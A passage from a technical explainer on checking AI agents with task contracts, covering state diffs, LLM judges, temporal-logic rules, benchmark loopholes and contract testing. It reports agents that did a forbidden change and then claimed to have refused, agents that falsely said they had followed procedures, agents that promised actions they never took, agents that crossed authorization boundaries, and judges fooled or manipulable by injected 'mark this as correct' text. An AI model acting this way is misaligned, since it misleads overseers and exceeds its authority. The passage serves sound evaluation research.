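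One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid for dinner. Abrich edited a run so that it sent one of the requests twice, and the run still passed. The checker matched each new request to an expected share by the coworker's name, so the duplicate counted as the same request, and no test counted the requests. Across 48 tasks, Abrich confirmed six wrongly accepted duplicates, all from two task templates. With a count added, the tests for both templates rejected all six and still passed the correct runs.

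WorkArena, which tests agents on business software in a browser, had a different bug. A script on the page set a flag if the agent filled in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the checker ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich designed the errors after reading the checkers' code, so these numbers show that the loopholes exist but don't measure how often agents trigger them.

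The checker for the refund contract should require exactly one new refund. If it only checks that the right order has a $40 refund, it will also pass an agent that issued two.

R3 also depends on the author's list of records that a refund may change. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), such a list for office work must also specify which fields may change, whether the agent may notify people, and whether the request includes a linked record in another tool.

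Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, built a checker for unwanted changes in customer-service and IT tasks. It saves the whole database before the test software deletes it, then compares every row with its initial version. To avoid false alarms, it ignores a list of volatile columns, such as timestamps, and each task specifies which changes count as damage. One task required the agent to stop until a review board had approved a change. Models from one family made the change but said they had refused, so a judge reading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

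Comparing the start and end states still misses any change that the agent later undoes. If the agent changes another customer's address and then restores it, the two copies are identical. Detecting the change requires the log of tool calls.

### CRM-Agent-Bench

Banerjee and colleagues combine nearly all of these checks in CRM-Agent-Bench, which Salesforce researchers released in October 2026. A contract there can draw on six families of checks, and each of the 555 tasks declares only the ones it needs:

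| Family | What the agent must do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions | Make the required tool calls successfully | 529 |
| Arguments | Give those calls the right inputs | 493 |
| Ordering | Make certain calls in sequence | 164 |
| Reply | Tell the user the required things | 402 |
| Target state | Leave named records with the right values | 180 |
| Prohibitions | Avoid forbidden actions, inputs and changes | 165 |

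Strict success requires a run to pass every check its task declares. A check the task doesn't declare should not count as passed.

Across sixteen systems, this strict success rate ranged from 64.32% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight were within 3 percentage points of each other, and a rerun could easily change their order because each system ran each task only once in this comparison.

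The duplicated $15.50 checkout shows how different checks catch different errors. The contract required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It also had to tell the customer about the 155 points, and the loyalty balance had to end at 155. The agent did all of this on its first turn. The simulated customer then pressed it for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again. The run contained every required call, in the right order and with the right inputs, and the reply had mentioned 155 points. Only the state check failed, because the balance was 310.

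The state check caught the second payment only because it included the loyalty points. Without them, the run would have passed even though the customer was charged twice. Only 200 of the 555 tasks have a check on any part of the final state, and only 45 list records that must stay unchanged. A similar duplicate could go unnoticed in many of the other tasks, so the true share of flawless runs may be somewhat lower than the strict success rate.

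The same table helps explain the gap of about 11 points between reply-only and strict scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the reply check on 371 of the 402 tasks that had one. The other 153 tasks had no reply check and counted as passes, which brought its reply-only score to 94.4%. Part of the gap therefore comes from tasks where the agent gave a good reply but took bad actions, and part from tasks that had no reply to check. Adding only the action check turned 45 to 50 passes per system into failures.

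The sixteen systems made 2,640 runs on the 165 tasks with at least one prohibition. They respected every prohibition in 91.2% of these runs but met the whole contract in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failed runs, 644 broke no prohibition and failed because the agent didn't do the permitted work properly. On tasks without prohibitions, the average strict success rate was 82.1%, although those tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

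A high pass rate on prohibitions can therefore be misleading when reported alone, since the agent that escalates everything can score well while customers never get their refunds. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest pass rate on prohibitions, at 95.2%, but it ranked 14th overall and made the fewest tool calls per task.

A prohibition also tests nothing if the agent has no way to break it. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by comparing all 206 forbidden actions in the contracts with the tools available in each business area, and every action matched a real tool. But their reference agent sees only some of the tools on each turn, so a forbidden tool may exist but be unavailable when the agent would otherwise be tempted to use it.

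### Criteria left to a judge

Some clauses, such as whether a reply explains a refusal clearly, can't be checked against a database field. CRM-Agent-Bench gives these criteria to an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini. The judge receives the user's instructions, the criteria and the agent's visible messages, but not the tool calls or the final state. For each criterion, it returns a yes or no, an explanation and an exact quotation from the conversation as evidence. It also flags any contradiction in the agent's messages.

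A program then confirms that the quotation occurs in the conversation. The run passes this part only if the judge accepts every criterion and reports no contradiction, and the judge can't overrule a failed check of another kind. The prompt labels the conversation as untrusted data so an agent can't pass by writing "mark this as correct" in its reply.

Even with these precautions, the judge made a mistake in the duplicated checkout. It correctly quoted the sentence about 155 points but reported no contradiction, even though the agent had denied a result it had obtained. Checking the quotation prevents invented evidence, but it can't make the judge notice a contradiction it has overlooked.

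Code is usually the better checker when the evidence is in a record. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared code checks and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. Code that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the LLM judge matched it on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2%, but small errors add up when a verdict depends on several items. The judge also saw only part of a terminal's output and had to infer the rest.

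*GAUGE*, from Amazon researchers, tested judges on a larger scale and examined whether satisfied customers have had their problems solved. The agents, 25 configurations of models from six providers, handled simulated retail and airline requests from the τ²-bench benchmark, producing about 3,700 conversations. The benchmark supplied the reference verdict, mostly by comparing the final database with the expected one.

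Two kinds of LLM judge scored the conversations from 1 to 7. The satisfaction judge played an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible messages. The policy-aware judge played a supervisor, saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored rule-following and task completion first. Three people also rated a sample of 150 conversations on how it felt to be served, without knowing how the tasks had turned out.

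The panel's satisfaction did not predict success, and 23 of the 40 conversations it was satisfied with had failed. Neither did its ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness or willingness to return. This is because the raters saw a polite conversation, which looks much the same whether or not the order changed in the database. One deliberately crippled agent ran out of steps in the middle of its tasks and completed none of them, but still averaged 4.6 out of 7.

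The policy-aware judge did better than the satisfaction judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the policy-aware judge, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 32.7% of those the satisfaction judge accepted and 40.2% of all conversations. The area under the ROC curve was 73% for the policy-aware judge and 49% for the satisfaction judge, which is about the same as chance.

A wrong acceptance rate of one in five is still high, and it depends heavily on the runs being judged. On the panel's sample, 47.6% of the conversations that Opus 4.8 accepted had failed, as had 50.9% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted. That sample had a higher failure rate and included the crippled agents. A company can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one set of agents will hold for another.

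The judge also rejected many successful conversations. The full set contained roughly 2,200 successes, and about 1,170 of them were among the judge's 1,460 acceptances. The judge scored the rest, nearly half, below the bar of 5. Some may have deserved a low score, because the judge also marked down poor service and broken rules, but its scores clearly can't replace a check of whether the task succeeded.

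Two of the conversations suggest that judges are better at catching errors in the text than actions the agent failed to take. In one, a maths tutor told a student that 11 players who each pass to every other player three times make 165 passes. The tutor's own working gave 30 passes per player, which makes 330. The student rated the conversation 10 out of 10, but the policy-aware judge gave it 1 out of 7 because the error was in the text. In the other, a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent said it had finished, but it had missed one order. The judge gave this 7 out of 7 even though it could see the tool calls, because catching the mistake required noticing that a call was missing.

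Judges also favour agents from their own model family. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Opus 4.8's favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale. Averaging four judges' scores didn't help separate agents of similar ability, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When two agents' true success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Opus 4.8 and the four-judge average each ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time. With larger differences, Opus 4.8 was wrong less than 1% of the time.

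For the refund contract, the judge should assess only language. It can decide whether the reply tells the customer the amount in words they would understand. A program should compare that amount with the payment record, since a judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether the shop refunded the $40.

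## Checking the path: rules over the sequence of actions

R1 requires the agent to verify the customer before any refund, so a checker can't test it by examining one call at a time. The same is true of rules about totals and required steps. Suppose the shop lets an agent refund up to $100 per customer without a manager. If the agent refunds a customer $60 and later refunds the same customer another $60, each call is within the limit but the total exceeds it. If the agent refunds the money and never tells the customer, it breaks R4 even though none of its calls is faulty.

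*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a paper on agent workflows in regulated businesses, defines its title term as a workflow that passes every individual check but still violates the policy, even though no component has failed. Xiao and colleagues built small examples of violations in which every call also appears in some compliant run. In one, the agent issues a refund before the policy check. In others, the agent edits a file after a money-laundering check should have frozen it, or makes a third transfer when the limit is two. A checker that looks at each call in isolation misses all of these, but their system, ContrAgent, catches them because it checks the whole sequence.

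### A logic for finite runs

ContrAgent's rules use linear temporal logic. Amir Pnueli introduced this notation in 1977 to reason about computer programs, which in theory may run forever. An agent's run ends, so researchers use a version for finite sequences. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) traces its rule language for agents to DECLARE, a 2007 system that applied the finite version to business workflows.

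The logic treats a run as a numbered list of actions. Simple statements, such as "this action is a refund", are true or false at each action. Operators then combine these statements across the run:

| Operator | Name | True at an action when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | There is a next action, and p is true there |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later action |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later action |
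| p U q | until | q is true now or later, and p is true at every action before that |
| p W q | weak until | p U q is true, or p stays true to the end of the run |

The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first action. For example, suppose a run consists of an identity check, a refund and a message, in that order. "F refund" is true at the first action because a refund comes later, and "G ¬refund" is false for the same reason. "X refund" is true because the refund comes immediately after the first action.

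*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that "next" is always false at the last action of a run, because no action follows it. A rule such as "G X p" therefore fails on every finite run, whatever p is.

The rule "no refund before an identity check" becomes

¬refund W verified

The agent must not refund until it has verified the customer, and if it never verifies the customer, it must never refund. The formula uses weak until (W) because strong until (U) would also require a successful identity check in every run. An agent that found the payment service down and escalated without checking anyone's identity would then fail, even though R5 allows it to do so.

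The rule "every refund is followed by a confirmation" becomes

G(refund → F message)

Here "message" means a message that states the amount. With X instead of F, the message would have to be the very next action, so an agent that first reread the payment record to confirm the refund had gone through would fail. With F, a single message after two refunds satisfies the rule for both. Preventing a duplicate refund requires a count, such as G(number of refunds ≤ 1), where a program updates the number after each action.

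The simple statements need precise definitions too. "Verified" should mean that the identity check returned a match, because an agent can run a check and ignore the answer. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long written instructions, reports that agents often ran a required verification and then acted against its result. Others skipped it and behaved as if it had passed. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. The match should also be for the right person. If one conversation involves two customers, the rule has to apply to each separately, or verifying one would permit a refund to the other.

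An agent that never issues a refund satisfies both formulas, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this when they asked agents questions about software repositories. They required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in a tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the pass rate rose, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals. A report on R1 should therefore state how many runs included a refund.

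### The refund rule as an automaton

A program can check any of these formulas by turning it into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the run one action at a time. The automaton for ¬refund W verified has three states and starts in "Unverified":

| Current state | After an identity match | After a refund | After anything else | Passes if the run ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
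| Unverified | Verified | Broken | Unverified | Yes |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

Here it is on two runs of the refund task:

| Step | Good run | State | Bad run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the order | Unverified | Opens the order | Unverified |
| 2 | Identity check matches | Verified | Reads the payment history | Unverified |
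| 3 | Reads the payment history | Verified | Refunds $40 | Broken |
| 4 | Refunds $40 | Verified | Identity check matches | Broken |
| 5 | Tells the customer the amount | Verified | Tells the customer the amount | Broken |

The two runs contain the same five actions and leave the same payment record, so a check on the final state passes both. The automaton fails the bad run at step 3, and the identity check at step 4 can't reverse that failure.

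With the confirmation rule, by contrast, the checker can't fail a run until the run is over, because the agent can still send the required message. The rule's automaton needs only two states, "Nothing owed" and "Message owed". A refund moves it to "Message owed", and a message with the amount moves it back. A run fails if it ends in "Message owed".

### When the environment breaks its side

ContrAgent runs one automaton for a contract's assumption, A, and another for its guarantee, G. When the run ends, each contract gets one of three values:

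| Value | Name | Meaning at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IDLE | The environment broke A |
| 0 | FAIL | A held, and the agent broke G |
| e | ACTIVE | A held, and the agent met G |

The value 1 is easy to misread as a pass. It means that the contract didn't apply, and it overrides any violation by the agent. Suppose the shop puts R1 in a contract that assumes a working payment service. If the service fails during a run in which the agent also refunds an unverified customer, the contract ends as IDLE and the refund isn't counted as a failure. But the agent didn't need the payment service to check the customer's identity. R1 should be in a separate contract without that assumption, so that the same run gets a FAIL.

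ContrAgent orders the values 0 < e < 1 and reports two verdicts for the whole run. The environment's verdict is the highest value among the contracts, and the agent's verdict is the lowest. With R1 in its own contract, the run above scores 1 for the environment and 0 for the agent. An engineer can then see that the payment service broke an assumption and that the agent also broke a rule.

### Scoring 4,464 customer-service runs

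Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. They turned each company's written policy into rules with help from a language model, and people inspected the rules before use. The final set had 37 rules that a program could check from the names, inputs and order of tool calls. The researchers left out any rule that depended on facts in the company's database.

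Each model tried each task four times. The table shows the share of tasks on which all four tries ended correctly, the share on which all four broke no rule, and the share on which all four did both:

| Model | Domain | Correct outcome | No rule broken | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 0% |
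| GPT-4.1 | Retail | 52.6% | 88.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Airline | 40.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Telecom | 19.3% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Retail | 38.6% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Airline | 26.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Telecom | 17.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Retail | 45.6% | 92.1% | 41.2% |
| o4-mini | Airline | 38.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | Telecom | 26.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |

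Claude 3.7's zeros come mostly from a rule in all three policies that forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs that ended correctly. Without that rule, its joint score rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom.

The rule also changes which model ranks first in retail. Claude 3.7 comes last with the rule and first without it, because the other models can't score above their outcome figures, the highest of which is 52.6%. The other rules still lower Claude 3.7's score by 10 points in airline and 6 in telecom. Some of the other models' violations seem more serious than a badly timed message. In telecom, for example, o4-mini often took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

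The checker always gives the same verdict on the same run, but it can only detect violations of rules that someone has written. On SOPBench, another set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded violations. Giving the checker perfect information about the most influential event, whether the main action had succeeded, raised the share only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. For 19 of the 23 models, the checker raised false alarms on under 1% of compliant runs.

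### Does the turn-taking rule belong in the contract?

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found the same behavior in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mixed text and tool calls 449 times in 140 runs. GPT-4.1 did so 29 times in 144 runs, and o4-mini never did. The behavior thus depends largely on the model, so a score on a contract that includes the rule partly reflects which company trained the model.

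The argument for including the rule is that the policy plainly forbids the behaviour, and a checker should apply the policy as written, even when a rule seems petty. The rule may also have a practical purpose. If the shop's software discards any text that accompanies a tool call, the customer never sees the message. And if the agent writes "I've refunded your $40" in the same turn as the refund call, it doesn't yet know whether the refund went through.

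But the rule also forbids "Let me look that up for you" alongside a harmless search. If the software displays such messages properly, the shop would probably accept the run, so the rule fails the earlier test for a required step. A narrower clause would prevent the real harm by forbidding the agent to tell the customer that an action has succeeded before the tool confirms it. The shop could still count turn-taking violations and report them separately. If its software loses the messages, the broad rule should stay in the contract.

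Sharma and colleagues observe that a prompt usually mixes commands an agent must obey with advice it may sensibly ignore, without marking which is which. They suggest more structured policies that label each rule as mandatory or optional. In a task contract, the owner can add these labels when approving the clauses.

### Rules that a model extracts

AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, so no one has to write them by hand. For the airline, the list included 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. It then judges the run against the rules, the predicted plan and the predicted final state, and gives scores from 0 to 100. GPT-5 mini did both the extracting and the judging, and the judging cost about 2 cents per run.

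The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs from τ²-bench. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Of the 723 violations, 449 were for mixing text with tool calls. The others included 11 cases in which Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Only o4-mini changed accounts without authenticating the customer. It did so 7 times, and a shop would care far more about these violations than about text mixed with tool calls.

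One airline run shows how much the 83% depends on the list of rules. A customer with overlapping flights asked the agent to cancel two of them, and it did so correctly. AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. It flagged four remarks, such as a comment that the new itinerary made more sense, and four turns that mixed text and tool calls. It also marked the agent down for not rereading the bookings after the cancellations, a step taken from the plan the model had predicted. Rereading is a sensible precaution because a tool call can fail silently, but the owner should decide whether to require it.

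The reliability checks were small. People reviewed 13 violations that the judge had reported in what agents said and found no false alarms, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Nine of 10 sampled rules matched the instructions fully, and the tenth was missing a condition. The model had also captured 9 of 10 sampled passages from the instructions, and the one it missed concerned formatting. The model can place the same instruction in two lists, so the agent can lose points twice for a single mistake.

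AgentPex's scores only weakly predicted whether a task had succeeded. The score for what the agent said had an area under the ROC curve of just 68% for detecting failed tasks. This is not surprising, since an agent can follow the rules and still get the task wrong. Checking rule-following therefore complements checking task success.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" when it reaches the correct final state through a violation. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, asks six yes-or-no questions about each successful run:

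- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report the data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer every direct question, or explain why not?

If U is 1 for a correct outcome and each answer I is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the adjusted score is

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

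A single "no" answer turns a success into a failure. The researchers tested three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with four tries per task. GPT-5 judged the answers, using the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

| Domain | Model | Success | Success with all six | All four tries succeed | All four succeed with all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
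| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on outcomes alone but lower once the six questions were included. Mistral often got refund arithmetic wrong or invented flight details, while Kimi's violations mostly concerned the policy. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call.

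This judge received more scrutiny than AgentPex's. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled assessments (89.3%). The researchers then reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Some false alarms were about wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". But reviewing runs the judge failed can't show how many violations it missed in the runs it passed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and judges tend to favour their own model family, so its lead may be somewhat overstated.

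"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these runs, because the formula treats a misquoted baggage rule and an unauthorised refund as equally disqualifying. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also found that some benchmark tasks penalised legitimate alternatives, and that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent then had no chance to act, and occasionally succeeded by accident as a result.

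### Results from newer models

A narrower definition of a violation gives much lower rates. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts only runs in which the agent reached the correct final state without first looking up a fact that the policy made relevant. For example, an airline customer says she booked this morning and wants to cancel under the 24-hour rule. If the agent takes her word for it and she is right, the final state is correct only by luck. R6 guards against the same kind of luck in the refund task.

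For each call that changed a record, a program worked out which facts the policy depended on, then searched the earlier tool results for them. It accepted any tool that supplied the same information. The researchers ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. These are the near-misses as a share of runs with at least one record-changing call:

| Model | Near-misses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 17.3% |
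| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.4% |

Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available. The researchers had added a dedicated tool for this check to the benchmark, but a flight search would also have counted.

The measured near-miss rate depends heavily on the quality of the search program. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of all runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of those labels. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every real near-miss, but most of its reports were false alarms, which would have raised the rate to between 17% and 20%. Anyone who uses a model to write path checks should test them on labelled runs before trusting the rate.

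Elkoussy and Perez tested more recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on artificial arithmetic tasks. Each prompt set out a procedure with loops and branches, and the expected run had 2 to 50 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Qwen3.5-397B did best, answering 98.9% correctly and passing 62.2% of the sequence checks. Part of the gap comes from models issuing several calls at once when the procedure lists them one after another. In a refund task, reading two charges at the same time would be harmless, so these figures probably overstate how often agents break an order that matters.

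The newest of these studies is a stress test. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authority but that also offered a tempting shortcut outside it. In one, the agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has, and it can also search a manager's mailbox for more material. A program looked for listed forbidden calls, and a language model judged whether the agent had done the task. Here are 4 of the 13 models:

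| Model | Did the task | Crossed a boundary | Did the task without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The small Ministral model has the best joint score of all 13, although seven others did at least as well on the task alone. Llama-4-Maverick hardly ever crossed a boundary, mainly because it completed so little of the work. Every task contained a temptation to cross a boundary, so these rates don't estimate how often agents do so in ordinary work. Some boundaries were unwritten professional norms, and people who reviewed 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. Even so, for 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one model completed the task without crossing a boundary, so most of the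 violations were avoidable.

### Facts outside the trajectory

Even a complete record of the agent's actions may not contain the fact that makes one of them wrong. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a "Team Reference Sheet" in a folder that an agent can open. The name sounds harmless, but the human resources department has put the file there temporarily, and only its own staff and managers are allowed to see it. Nothing the agent can see reveals this.

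In the refund task, the shop's fraud team might have frozen a customer's account in a system that the agent can't query. The agent verifies the customer, finds the duplicate charge, refunds $40 and sends the message. The run satisfies every formula in this section, but the shop has refunded a frozen account. A checker with access to the fraud system could detect the problem, but failing the agent for it would be unfair. The shop could add an assumption that the account isn't frozen, and such runs would then end as IDLE. It would be better to give the agent a way to look up the account's status and add a clause that requires the lookup before any refund.

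## Testing the contract before it is used

A contract can have bugs, just as a program can. A clause may demand something impossible, and a checker may pass bad runs or fail good ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had checkers that could return the wrong verdict, and seven had tasks with shortcuts or other setup faults.

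Five tests catch many of these errors before the contract scores any agent. They run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. A reference solution passes.
2. A run that does nothing fails.
3. A run with well-formed but wrong results fails.
4. A correct run that differs from the reference solution passes.
5. Two people who read the request reach the same verdicts.

### The reference solution must pass

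A reference solution is a run that somebody has written to do the task correctly. If it fails, either the task is impossible or a checker is broken. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a passing reference solution as proof that a task is solvable. Running the reference solution takes little compute because it calls no language model.

In the refund contract, R6 could fail this test. It requires the agent to establish that the shop has not already refunded the second charge. Suppose the order tool lists charges but not refunds. The engineer's reference run verifies the customer, reads both charges, refunds $40 and sends the message, but the run fails R6 because no tool result shows the refund history. Every agent would fail for the same reason. The engineer can fix this by giving the agent a tool that reads past refunds.

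The engineer could easily miss this, because they set up the test data and already know there was no earlier refund. They might write a reference solution that states this as a fact. Bercovich (2026) warns against such solutions in *Good Benchmarks*, whose advice comes from building Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents. A reference solution should investigate the problem as an agent would, using only information the agent can get. If it goes straight to the answer, the instructions may be incomplete.

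Each limit in a contract needs a reference run that lands exactly on it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had several tasks that told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models that followed the instruction and gave better scores to models that ignored the stated goal. To test the shop's $100 refund limit, one reference run should refund exactly $100.

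### A run that does nothing must fail

In one task from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The benchmark checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that stops immediately also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of the 35% reported for an agent built on GPT-4o. It scored 6% on the retail tasks. Repeating the tasks wouldn't reveal the flaw in the check, since the do-nothing agent passes the same ones every time.

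The refund contract has a similar hole. Suppose the customer is mistaken and the two $40 charges are for two separate orders. The agent should refund nothing and explain the charges. A do-nothing run passes, because R1 and R6 only restrict refunds, R2, R4 and R5 don't apply, and no record has changed. The contract needs another clause:

- **R7.** If the second charge is not a duplicate, the agent refunds nothing and tells the customer what each charge was for.

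Other trivial agents are worth trying. Zhu and colleagues built one that replies with all the data it can find, and it scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. Such an agent could pass R7 if the checker only searched the reply for the two order numbers. The shop could also try an agent that always escalates and one that always refunds $40, which should fail whenever the customer is mistaken.

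Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents. A satisfaction rate of 45% looks much less impressive if an agent that does nothing gets 38%.

### Well-formed wrong results must fail

AutoDataBench, from September 2026, tests whether AI agents can write new tasks for other agents, each with its own checker. It rejects any task with one of eight defects. The first is a checker that tests whether the output exists, parses or has the right shape, but not whether it is correct. To detect this, the judge lists every assertion in the checker, crosses out those that a well-formed file of wrong values would satisfy, and checks whether any remain.

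In the exercise on a possible checker for R2 and R4, the wrong run refunds $4 on a different order by the same customer, then tells the customer it has refunded $4.

| Assertion | Does the wrong run satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The payment system shows one new refund | Yes |
| The amount is a positive number with two decimal places | Yes |
| The order belongs to this customer | Yes |
| The refund's status is "processed" | Yes |
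| The reply states the same amount as the refund record | Yes |

Nothing is left, because even the last assertion only compares two things the agent produced and doesn't check their meaning. The fix is to add the expected values, so that the amount must be $40.00 and the order must be the one the shop charged twice.

Another of the eight defects is an answer the agent can find without doing the task. If the test database contains the note "duplicate charge, refund 40", an agent can pass R6 without comparing any charges. A third is a task that nobody can solve.

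Three more defects concern copying. The new task may be the original with different names and numbers, a copy from elsewhere, or a duplicate of another task in the same batch. The shop should watch for copying in its own test cases, because twenty cases that differ only in the customer's name and the amount test the same situation twenty times. The remaining two defects, using a forbidden model and failing to deliver exactly one task, mostly reflect the rules of the exercise.

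Five AI agents each wrote two tasks based on each of 24 original tasks. No agent scored above 0.2 out of 1, mainly because 75% to 85% of the tasks were too easy or too hard for the model they targeted. Among the tasks of suitable difficulty, at most 10% had defects for four of the agents. For the fifth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 7 of 12 had defects, apparently because it stayed too close to the originals.

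Luo and colleagues also reviewed how the agents had worked. Agents routinely tried wrong answers on their checkers, but they didn't confirm that a checker enforced its stated requirements or that it still returned a score when a run failed.

Both omissions matter for the refund contract. A run that refunds $400 without an identity check will fail because of R1, even if the checker for R2 is broken. Each wrong run should therefore contain a single error, and the engineer should confirm that it fails on the intended clause. The engineer should also try a run with no refund record, because if the checker crashes and the test software discards the run, the satisfaction rate will leave out some of the worst runs.

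### Why checks of form are more common

The same weakness appears in working software. For their October 2026 study of 40 agent programs, Weng and colleagues had an AI agent derive each model call's expected contract from a description of the call's job. The agent listed the ways the call could go wrong and proposed constraints to prevent them. A constraint had to meet three conditions:

- Without it, a specific failure could happen.
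- It rejects no legitimate behaviour.
- The other constraints do not already imply it.

A contract's author can apply the same conditions to each clause.

The programs failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. This share was 64% in the median program and ranged from 33% to 85%. The median call met a third of its contract, and only 26 of the 492 calls (5.3%) met all of it. The most common gap was a partial check, which covered only some values or some paths through the program.

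The worst gaps were in constraints on replies, where 72% of the expected constraints were unmet, even though the programs used code for 97% of the constraints they did place. Of the checks after a call, 557 extracted or tidied the reply, 479 handled errors or retried, and only 114 tested whether a value belonged to an allowed set or range.

STORM, one of the research programs in the study, uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate. It prompts the model to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case or refuses to answer, the program approves the topic.

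Developers probably check form more often than meaning because a malformed reply tends to crash the program, which prompts them to add a check, while a plausible wrong reply doesn't. A form check also needs only the reply, so one parser can work for thousands of tasks. Checking meaning also requires facts that somebody has to supply, such as which tools the program offered the model or which order the shop charged twice.

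Weng and colleagues judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps to be technically exploitable, so the 5.3% figure doesn't mean that the other 95% of calls are dangerous. In only 114 of those 290 was the missing constraint itself part of the route to harm. But they excluded gaps that would only cause a failed or poor-quality run, and a satisfaction rate should count those. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of those faults in tests. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases.

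### Other correct solutions must pass

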